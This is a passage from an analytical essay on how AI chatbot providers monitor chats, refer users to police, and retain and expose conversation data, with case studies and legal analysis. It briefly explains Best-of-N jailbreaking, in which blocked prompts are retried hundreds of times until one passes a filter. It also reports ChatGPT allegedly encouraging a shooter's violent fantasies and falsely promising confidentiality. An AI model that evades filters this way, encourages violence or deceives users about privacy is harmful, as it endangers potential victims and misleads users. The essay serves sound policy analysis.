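If OpenAI had reported the account in June, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have spoken to the teenager and her family and found out whether she could get a gun. Canadian police can ask a court for a warrant to remove weapons from someone who is a danger to others. The police might also have warned the school or arranged a psychiatric assessment. Documents released since the attack describe her as "obsessed" with guns, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. People around her may therefore have had other evidence, which the police could have brought together after a report.

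None of this was certain to stop her. The police might have concluded, as OpenAI did, that she had described violent thoughts and scenes but no plan. Even if officers had taken a weapon from her, a determined person could have found another in eight months.

A report in June couldn't have included anything she wrote on the second account. OpenAI probably missed a better chance to alert the police there, since the alleged conversations about firearms and mass-casualty planning would have made a much stronger referral. The ban may have made her harder to watch, because it closed the one account that OpenAI's staff knew to be worrying. A provider could leave such an account open and keep reading, but it would then still be serving someone it considers dangerous. It could instead recognise returning users by their phone numbers, payment details or devices, but it would have to keep those details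 about everyone it has banned, including those it banned by mistake.

Hindsight can also lead people to judge the June decision too harshly, because the reviewers didn't know which of the alarming accounts belonged to a future killer. If 500 accounts looked equally bad and only one user went on to attack anyone, reporting them all would have sent the police to 499 people who never attacked anyone. That might be worthwhile if a trained officer made a discreet inquiry each time, but much less so if armed officers came to the door. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts looked like this one, so outsiders can't tell whether its leaders ignored a rare warning or a fairly common one.

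### How many people OpenAI reports

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries they went to, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so 200 referrals is about one for every six million. The number is also very small compared with a crude estimate of killings by users. The United Nations counted about 458,000 intentional killings worldwide in 2021. If ChatGPT's users killed at the world's average rate, they would be responsible for roughly 17,000 deaths every quarter. They are probably less violent than average, and most killers presumably never mention their plans to a chatbot. Still, OpenAI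 clearly isn't reporting everyone who talks about hurting somebody.

The total doesn't show whether the referrals were right. Under the made-up figures used earlier for a police visit, a provider should tell the police once the probability of real danger exceeds 30%. If all 200 cases only just passed that threshold, about 140 of the people reported would have been harmless, and the policy would still have been sensible under those figures. To judge the referrals, the public would need to know what the police found, and even that would be an imperfect check, because an officer who prevents an attack and one who visits a harmless person may both have nothing to report.

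OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, a boy of eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter in which it made the 200 referrals that his case is supposed to illustrate.

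The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the objection is serious, because a message such as "yes, tonight" can't be understood without the question before it, and a description of a killing looks different if the chatbot proposed the scene. The replies may also show that the chatbot encouraged the user, which gives the provider a reason to leave them out. Still, a detailed plan to kill a child is alarming whatever the chatbot said, and nobody would want investigators to wait for a complete record. A provider can avoid the problem by sending both sides of the relevant exchange from the start. This reveals somewhat more of the chat, but the added context helps the user more than the loss of privacy harms them.

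OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company hasn't committed to publishing outcomes or a breakdown by country.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic called the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning and banned him. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes this timeline from the San Francisco Standard, which obtained the police report. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

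According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told the police that a user was going to kill everyone at the company but gave them no transcript. The officers therefore had to rely on a summary by the people he had threatened, which went further than the words quoted from his chat. The delay is also hard to reconcile with an emergency, because Anthropic called far too late if it thought the man might come that weekend, and otherwise it had time to prepare a fuller report.

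The Standard has since obtained more records, which The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises. Anthropic filed at least nine reports in San Francisco in 2026 about threats to its staff or offices. Five were about messages sent to Claude or customer support, and in each case Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as a name, email address, phone number or billing address. In the August case, the employee who spoke to the police wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted the threat on record.

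Another user threatened in July to bring plastic explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude answered with a suicide helpline and the emergency number, and Anthropic filed a report the next day. Its analyst told the police that the threat wasn't credible, since no attack had happened. A report made after the threatened time can't prevent that attack, but it may help if the person tries again.

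In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote to Anthropic's customer support that he would come to the office with a pistol. A security employee at the company found that he had a criminal history involving violence and considered the threat credible, but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man, who still uses Claude, later said Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.

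Any employer may report threats against its staff, and the Oklahoma case is hardly different from a threat in an angry letter. The fear was also reasonable, because security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby within days of the August messages, after he said that an executive would be killed. But few employers can read what millions of people write in private. A provider that is both the possible victim and the judge of the evidence will be tempted to report cases it would dismiss if the target were a stranger. A reviewer outside the company's security team could at least ask whether staff would have reported the same words about another company's chief executive.

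In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman threatened a target outside the company. Early on a Saturday in October, or shortly before, she told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next night she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said that she admitted using Claude like a diary.

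A named target and a new gun make this a stronger case for a referral than most. The criminal charge is harder to assess. Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Her lawyer could argue that someone who writes in a diary isn't sending a threat to anyone, while prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff can read the chats and did. If the prosecutors are right, monitoring helps create the offence it detects, because the same words in a notebook would not be a crime. A provider can have good reason to check whether someone is about to attack without wanting her punished for what she wrote, but once it calls the police, it can't control whether she is charged.

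### What American law allows and requires

American law generally doesn't require a company to report a planned shooting. The Stored Communications Act bars email and messaging services from disclosing their users' messages in most circumstances, but a provider may disclose them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (2026) uses much the same standard. This emergency exception may partly explain why providers look for imminent danger, since a plan for next year leaves the police time to get a warrant. Another exception lets a provider disclose messages when it must to protect its own rights or property.

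It isn't clear that the Act protects chatbot users. OpenAI relied on it when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. On 3 December 2026 the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure. The Act allows the recipient of a message to consent, and the recipient of a message to a chatbot may well be the company that runs it. The judge was deciding only whether to seal court papers. But if other courts hold that the Act doesn't apply, it won't limit voluntary referrals, and users will depend largely on the provider's own rules.

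Once an American provider knows of apparent child sexual abuse images, federal law requires it to report them to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whether or not anyone is in imminent danger. A provider that fails to report them can face heavy fines. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material. It also defines the material as visual, so a written story doesn't by itself trigger the duty to report.

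OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of referrals for violence. Many of these reports probably come from matches with known images. New images are harder to judge. In 2022 the New York Times described a father who had photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but the company refused to restore his account.

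A company's search can also count legally as a government search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by businesses acting for their own purposes, and courts have generally let prosecutors use what providers find when they scan their services voluntarily. But if the government requires a search, or encourages it strongly enough, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railway companies this way when they drug-tested employees, even for some tests that federal regulations permitted but did not require. If a law ordered providers to scan every chat for threats, defendants could make the same argument, and a judge might exclude evidence from the scans.

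When a provider passes something on, the police may look again at what the company has already examined, but they may need a warrant to go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had opened. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where the *Wilson* rule applies, a user loses some legal protection as well as some privacy when a reviewer reads a chat, because the police can then read the same passage without a warrant.

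### The therapist's duty to warn

In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats of violence against victims who can reasonably be identified.

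OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. It has made a similar defence over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Comparing a chatbot to a therapist is partly apt, because either may be the only one to hear of a planned attack. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess danger and can ask another question. A therapist can also see the patient more often, involve the family or arrange a hospital stay before calling the police. OpenAI's reviewers can't talk to the user, and they choose which cases to report from the chats of more than a billion people. A duty to recognise every danger in those chats would require OpenAI to monitor all of them.

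That objection is much weaker once staff have read the chats. In June 2025 about a dozen employees were discussing one person, and the number of other users didn't affect what they knew about her. The law could therefore create a duty that begins only when a human reviewer concludes that a user is seriously dangerous, much as the duty to report abuse images begins when the provider knows of them. This would be fairer than holding a provider responsible for every message on its servers, but it would also give companies a reason not to read chats, because a service like AI Dungeon, whose staff don't read private stories, could never acquire the duty.

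Even a therapist's duty to warn might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of the messages don't mention the school or anyone suing the company. A California therapist whose patient spoke of attacking an unnamed crowd might have no identifiable victim to warn. The families have another argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with therapists, since no competent therapist would help a patient imagine her fame after a massacre. If ChatGPT made the attack more likely, OpenAI may be responsible for what its product wrote, whether or not it should have called the police.

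Therapists also usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, so that patients can decide what to say. ChatGPT allegedly promised a confidentiality that didn't exist. Such a promise is unfair to a harmless user and may lead a dangerous one to reveal more.

It is also uncertain whether the duty to warn saves lives. In a 2014 study of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways that affect homicide. The laws may lead therapists to avoid dangerous patients, and patients may hide violent thoughts from a therapist who has to report them. Chatbot users could plausibly hide such thoughts too.

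### A low threshold or a high one

The case for reporting more people is that a reviewer has only the chat, while the police may be able to find out whether the user has bought a rifle or threatened a former partner before. A sentence that seems ambiguous to OpenAI might be decisive to an officer who knows the user's history. On this view, the provider should report any plausible threat and let the police determine which ones are serious.

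This works only if the police investigate quietly and competently. Some will, but others may send armed officers to someone in a mental crisis. Roughly a fifth of the people in the Washington Post's database of fatal shootings by American police had shown signs of mental illness. OpenAI says it reports only imminent risks because wider reporting could cause unintended harm. A police file can also affect a harmless person for years. Officers who receive thousands of weak reports will learn to ignore them.

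A better argument for a lower threshold is that by the time danger is imminent, it is often too late to act. Someone may prepare an attack for months and mention the date only that morning, and a reviewer might not open the flag until the afternoon. A provider that waits for imminence loses the time when talking to the family or removing a gun could do the most good. But a person months away from violence may also change their mind, and a milder response can still work. A distant but credible threat is therefore a reason to do something, though not necessarily to send the police.

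However, people who fear a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot, which then can't direct them to someone who can help. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of stabbing their own children. These thoughts horrify them and aren't a sign of danger, but they can look terrible in a report. Users who really are planning violence can switch to another company's chatbot or run a model on their own computer, though not all of them do. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

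A provider that operates worldwide must also consider which country's police it is telling. Some governments treat criticism as terrorism, and a report about violent language could expose a dissident. OpenAI sent the Brazilian case through the FBI, which adds a check but also means that another organisation holds the text. A provider could refuse to report to certain governments, but people in those countries would then have less protection from real attacks.

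On balance, using two thresholds makes sense. If violence seems both credible and imminent, the provider should call the police at once. If it seems credible but has no date, the provider could ask a specialist threat-assessment team, where one exists, for an inquiry instead of an emergency response. The provider should send the relevant exchange, including the chatbot's replies and anything that suggests fiction or a joke. It should tell the user afterwards unless that would endanger someone. In Tumbler Ridge, such a system might have led to a referral in June without anyone having to claim that an attack was imminent.

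OpenAI announced in October that it also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat, without referring the user to police, when the user keeps fixating on hurting another person. This spares harmless users a police visit, but ending the chat alone protects the possible victim no better than a ban does.

Outsiders can't check any of these choices unless providers describe them. *AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno published by the Canadian think tank CIGI on 23 November 2026, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about their approach to violent content. Brinsa, who discusses the paper alongside the San Francisco and Florida cases, complains that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. OpenAI, which wasn't one of the paper's three companies, has published more about its process,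 but not its structured criteria.

Providers can reasonably keep some details secret, such as the phrases that trigger a flag, because publishing them would help people avoid them. This reason doesn't justify withholding the number of users they report, the share of those users whom the police find harmless, or the time between a message and a call to the police. For example, knowing that Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to call would do little to help someone planning an attack.

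## How long chats are kept and who else can obtain them

OpenAI's lawyers could count more than 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats because the company had kept the chats. Monitoring leads providers to keep records because software needs earlier flags or messages to detect a pattern, and reviewers need a copy to read. A banned user also can't appeal properly if the evidence is gone, and a provider that calls the police may later have to show what it acted on.

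Courts, police, hackers and any future owner of the company may be able to obtain a stored chat, whatever the provider's reason for keeping it.

### Current retention periods

Providers keep most chats because users want to come back to them, not for safety reasons. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies, help pages and settings screens of five chatbots as of February 2026. The table gives the retention periods for four of them, updated where possible from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The periods for Grok come from an older page by its maker, xAI (2025), but ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms of service, found the same 30-day deletion period in xAI's May 2026 terms.

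| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | No fixed period given | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary or private chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | No separate period given | Up to 30 days |
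| Chats that people have reviewed | No separate period given | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | No separate period given | No separate period given |
| Flagged chats | No separate period given | No separate period given | Up to 2 years | No separate period given |
| Safety scores | No period given | No period given | Up to 7 years | No period given |

All four companies make exceptions for legal or security reasons. OpenAI and xAI may also keep a deleted chat if they had already removed identifying details and separated it from the account. DeepSeek, the Chinese service that is the fifth chatbot in Christakis's comparison, does not clearly state how long it keeps reviewed chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the six American developers whose policies it examined keep chats indefinitely. It also reports that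 OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents, so even a user who reads the privacy policy may miss the relevant rule.

Anthropic looks worst in the last two rows partly because it is the only one of the four companies that publishes those numbers. The other three may have longer retention periods that they don't publish.

The difference between 72 hours and 30 days for temporary chats is larger than it may seem. If users start ten million such chats a day, a provider that keeps them for 72 hours holds about 30 million at any time, and one that keeps them for 30 days holds about 300 million. Google uses its 72 hours to answer the user, recover from system failures and protect people from harm. OpenAI says it may keep its copy for safety purposes. Google's practice suggests that running a temporary chat takes a few days of storage at most, so the rest of OpenAI's 30 days needs a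 justification from safety. (Business customers often get shorter periods, although Anthropic began keeping their data for 30 days on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).)

### What would be stored without monitoring

Providers would keep most chats even if they stopped monitoring them. Chat history and memory are product features, and companion chatbots depend on them more than most chatbots do. Providers also keep chats for training. King and colleagues found that all six developers train on users' chats by default, and Christakis reports that Anthropic made this its default in September 2025. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of a chat for up to five years, unless the user deletes the chat.

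In July 2024, Anthropic's retention page, *How long do you store personal data*, already gave two years for flagged chats and seven for safety scores. Those periods therefore result from monitoring, while the five-year period came with training. If a Claude user refuses training and deletes a chat, it normally disappears within 30 days. If the software has flagged the chat, Anthropic may keep it for two years, about 24 times as long.

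Google's three-year period for keeping reviewed chats can't be divided this way, because it covers both quality and safety reviews. Users can stop the quality reviews by turning off a setting called Keep Activity, but the safety reviews continue.

Feedback buttons create long-lived records too. Christakis points out that at OpenAI and xAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years, down from ten in 2024, so a Claude chat that a user rates may be kept longer than one in which a user types a threat.

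Advertising gives a provider another reason to keep what it knows about its users. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It personalises them by default, using past chats and stored memories if the user has memory switched on.

Monitoring adds fewer chats than these features do, but they are the ones users would least like others to see. In the earlier example, about a million of every billion conversations were flagged. At that rate, a provider that handled a billion conversations a month and kept each flagged one for two years would hold about 24 million, nearly all harmless. If it deleted every conversation that the second automated check cleared, it would hold about 260,000. According to Anthropic's page, the two-year period applies to chats that its automated systems flag. The page doesn't mention a shorter period for flags that a person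 later dismisses.

Safety scores reveal much less than text. Christakis explains that Anthropic can use old scores to see whether a classifier flags more or fewer chats over time. But Anthropic can keep a score after deleting the chat that would explain it. If a classifier flagged a novelist's murder scene in 2026, the novelist could still have a high score for violence on file in 2033, five years after Anthropic had deleted the scene.

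### Lawsuits

In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement, and the chats might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered chats from free accounts and most paid personal ones, including chats that users had deleted. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

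OpenAI called the demand an overreach. It said it was no longer required to keep new chats after 26 September 2025. A month later it was still storing some data from April to September, though no longer for users in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025, after being promised it would be gone within 30 days, had no way to make OpenAI delete it on time.

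According to the second part of Christakis's study (June 2026), a federal court in Manhattan then ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give the other side's lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Within three months the demand had grown by "a further 108 million de-identified conversations in all", which could mean a total of 108 or 128 million.

OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. But the publishers had a reasonable argument for a random sample, since measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles also requires looking at chats in which it didn't. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so they were mostly available because OpenAI stores chat histories, not because of the order or safety monitoring.

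The newsletter Blockworks reports that Judge Sidney Stein gave chats less protection than wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily disclosed" them to the provider. Chats do differ from wiretapped calls in that way, but the law also protects what patients voluntarily tell their doctors. De-identifying the 20 million strangers' chats reduces the harm to their privacy but doesn't remove it. If one chat in a thousand still had enough detail to identify its author, that would be 20,000 chats.

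Chats can also become evidence against the people who wrote them. Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026) says the Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. That is very few for services with more than a billion users, though reporters can't have found every case.

In the best-known case, a criminal defendant, Heppner, had asked Claude for reports on his defence strategy and possible arguments. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff refused to treat about 31 of the resulting documents as privileged. Blockworks adds that investigators had found the documents when they searched his home, so a shorter retention period at Anthropic wouldn't have helped him. Christakis notes that another ruling, *Warner*, conflicts with this one on whether notes prepared with AI for a lawsuit lose their legal protection.

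Most people are more likely to face a demand for their chats in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. The other side can ask the user for the chats without going to the provider. Someone who routinely deletes old chats may have nothing to hand over, but anyone who starts deleting once a lawsuit is likely can be penalised for destroying evidence.

### Requests from the police

Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for information other than content, such as account details, up from the 119 it reported for the same months of 2025. Requests for content rose more than fivefold, from 26 to 146, much faster than the number of users. Emergency requests rose from one to 28.

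The 146 requests for content are still a small total, fewer than the referrals OpenAI made on its own initiative in the following three months. For now, police may be more likely to learn of a ChatGPT user because OpenAI reported the chat than because an officer asked for it. The comparison is rough because one request or referral can cover several accounts.

The Stored Communications Act generally requires American police to get a warrant for the contents of messages. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet-law centre at Stanford University, argues that both prompts and replies count as "contents". The ruling on the Tumbler Ridge papers has since made it less certain that the Act covers chatbots at all. The digital-rights group EFF argues that the Constitution requires a warrant regardless of the Act, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in a chat, as they do in an email. Blockworks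 suggests that prosecutors could probably get chats just by asking, but that is doubtful, partly because OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content.

The police can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data while they apply for a warrant. Under American law, a request lasts 90 days, and the police can renew it once. Christakis warns that such requests override both the delete button and temporary chats, usually without the user knowing.

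In a newer kind of request, police give a provider the text of a prompt and ask who typed it. In October 2025 Forbes reported on a warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from two harmless prompts that a suspect in a child-abuse investigation had mentioned to an undercover agent. The prompts were so unusual that probably only one user had typed them. If police instead asked for everyone who had typed a question about an untraceable poison, the list would include many innocent people, such as crime writers. A provider can answer such requests only if it has kept the text in searchable form.

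### Breaches and shared links

In September 2024 a hacker stole data from Muah.AI, a site that offers AI girlfriends. According to Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, the breach included 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts. Many of the prompts were sexual, and some described the abuse of children. The prompts were linked to email addresses, some of which contained the user's real name. The breach exposed ordinary lonely users along with people whom a child-protection investigator might want to find.

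Chats can also become public without being hacked. Fortune (2025) reported that when Grok users pressed the share button, for example to email a chat to themselves, xAI published the link on Grok's website, where search engines could find it. About 370,000 transcripts became searchable this way. xAI's help page had warned only that a search engine might index a link if the user posted it publicly. King and colleagues mention that OpenAI dropped a similar feature after a public backlash, and that Amazon also lets search engines index shared chats from its Nova chatbot, though without the user's name.

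A shorter retention period limits how much a hacker can steal at once. It protects chats shared by link much less, because search engines and strangers can copy a page before the provider deletes it.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

Some chats reach other companies while the user is still typing. Many websites contain trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do so that the site can measure its advertising or improve its design. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested what these programs collect on chatbot sites.

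For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent. Seventeen of the sites shared some information with at least one outside company, and 15 sent out the address or identifier of the individual chat. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's designers can watch it later. All three companies named some outside recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity.

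Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 sites in May, including 17 that specialise in health, law or education. They asked the general chatbots about the weather and a dentist, and told the health chatbots about anxiety and an interest in medication. A modified browser showed which program had read which part of the page.

Twenty-one sites sent the chat's title to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact prompt. On 15 of the 21, one company received both the user's email address, sometimes scrambled, and something from the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, sent the chat's title and the email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

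The titles leak because a chatbot summarises each conversation in a few words and often uses the summary as the title of the web page. Trackers collect page titles on all kinds of sites, including news sites, where the title is only a headline. On Character.AI, the title was the name of the character the user was talking to, which may be revealing on its own.

Both studies have limits. The researchers tested websites but not phone apps, used invented accounts and ran only a few sessions on each site. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so a more careful user might have leaked less. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before the team finished its tests. The results show that the text reached Google or Meta and that safety monitoring played no part in sending it, but they don't show what either company did with it.

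When Jazlan and colleagues tested chatbots' private modes, no outside company received any of the conversation or the user's identity. A provider could give ordinary chats much of the same protection by using a neutral page title and keeping session-replay tools off any page that shows a conversation.

### The sale of Character.AI

A provider that keeps every promise about its users' chats can still go bankrupt. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The company could now sell its users' conversations, along with its other assets, to pay its debts.

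Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A buyer nevertheless won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale still needs court approval. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

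Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy promised not to pass on personal information can't sell it until an ombudsman has been appointed to advise the court on users' privacy. This protection is much weaker if the policy says that user data may go to a new owner, as many policies do.

Deleting all chats would protect privacy best, but it would hurt many users. For someone who has talked to the same character for two years, the stored chats are a large part of the companion. It would be better to transfer an adult's chats only if the user agrees, and to delete all other chats after a few months. The buyer would presumably pay less, so the company's creditors would recover less money. The new owner should also have to keep the old limits on training, advertising and staff access, because users accepted those limits when they decided what to confide.

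Most of what Character.AI is selling exists because users wanted a continuing relationship with a companion. Any provider that also keeps a separate store of flagged chats should delete it before a sale, except for chats in open cases. The stored chats are not needed to run the companion, and a new owner with different views on sex or politics could judge them by different rules.

### A test for a retention period

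A provider that cites safety as the reason for a retention period should be able to say which detection task would fail if it deleted the text sooner. It should also ask whether a smaller record would be enough for that task. The periods in this table are suggestions.

| Task | What the provider needs to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering one message or reply | Nothing | Until the reply is finished |
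| Noticing repeated attempts | Dates and categories of earlier flags | A few weeks |
| Reviewing a flag | The flagged chat and its context | Until the reviewer decides |
| Hearing an appeal against a ban | The passages behind the ban and their context | Until the deadline for appeals has passed |
| Supporting a referral | The exchange sent to the police and its context | Until the police and courts have finished |
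| Recognising a banned user who returns | A phone number, payment detail or device, in scrambled form | As long as the ban lasts |
| Checking whether a classifier has changed | Daily totals, without account names | Years |

Only three of these tasks require the text after the reply is finished, and they concern a small number of people. Anthropic's seven-year retention period may be reasonable for totals, but a provider can track a classifier's behaviour without recording whose chat received which score. Once a reviewer dismisses a flag, no task in the table requires the chat, though the provider may want to keep a few dismissed cases briefly to check its reviewers' work.

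The hardest case is danger that builds up slowly, because a list of earlier flags won't include messages that seemed harmless when the user wrote them, such as a question about when a warehouse closes. If the user hasn't deleted the chat, a reviewer with good reason can still open it in the ordinary history. Keeping chats longer for safety therefore matters mainly for deleted and temporary chats. People planning violence have a reason to use those, but so does anyone who wants to talk about an illness or an affair without leaving a record.

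A provider can use its own data to help decide how long to keep deleted and temporary chats. For each case that reviewers confirmed in the past year, it could record the age of the oldest message that affected the decision. Suppose that message was less than 14 days old in 95% of cases. Keeping these chats for 30 days instead of 14 would then more than double the number in storage and help with at most one confirmed case in 20. This record would leave out any case that depended on text the provider had already deleted. To estimate how many such cases there are, the provider could keep volunteers' chats for longer, though few volunteers would be planning an attack.

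## Monitoring across conversations without staff reading them

A danger that builds slowly may be spread across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may mean the person is planning a break-in.

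An attacker can also automatically rephrase a blocked request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "Best-of-N jailbreaking", or trying hundreds of versions of the same prompt until one succeeds. If a filter stops 99% of versions and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A tally of earlier flags can expose many of these attackers, but not the person in Houze's example, who may never set off a flag. To catch that person, the software needs some information about the first conversation when it checks the second. The industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

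A provider could store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of the chats themselves, but the embeddings would need almost as much protection. In 2023, the computer scientist John Morris and colleagues showed that they could reconstruct 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. In most designs, the text still has to exist somewhere for a while, and the aim is to limit who can read it and what they can learn from it.

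### Summaries of what many users do

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that shows the company's staff what people use Claude for without showing them the chats. A language model reads each conversation and extracts a few facts about it, such as the topic and the language, leaving out names and other private details. Software then turns the topic summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private details. Clio discards clusters that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone. An employee might see a cluster called "Write scenes for crime novels" but not the scenes themselves.

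Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are messier, since a single conversation may move from a tax form to a divorce. The test also measured only whether Clio recognised topics, which is much easier than recognising dangerous people.

That is often enough for learning about users in general. In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio to estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional, such as requests for personal advice, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Clio can also help a provider find its classifiers' mistakes without people reading random chats. Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with its classifiers' flags and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged some job seekers who uploaded their CVs and some players discussing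 combat in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also missed some prohibited material when users asked Claude to translate it.

The minimum cluster size protects the privacy of people with unusual lives, but it also means Clio can miss a dangerous individual. If a cluster needs 100 users, Clio won't report one teenager who keeps returning to the idea of a massacre. It works much better against a group of accounts that all do the same thing, and Anthropic used it to find a network producing spam for search engines. Anthropic has to identify such accounts to ban them, so for safety investigations it also runs Clio with the results linked to individual accounts. Used this way, Clio is a monitoring tool, and users' privacy depends on Anthropic's limits on which employees can see the results.

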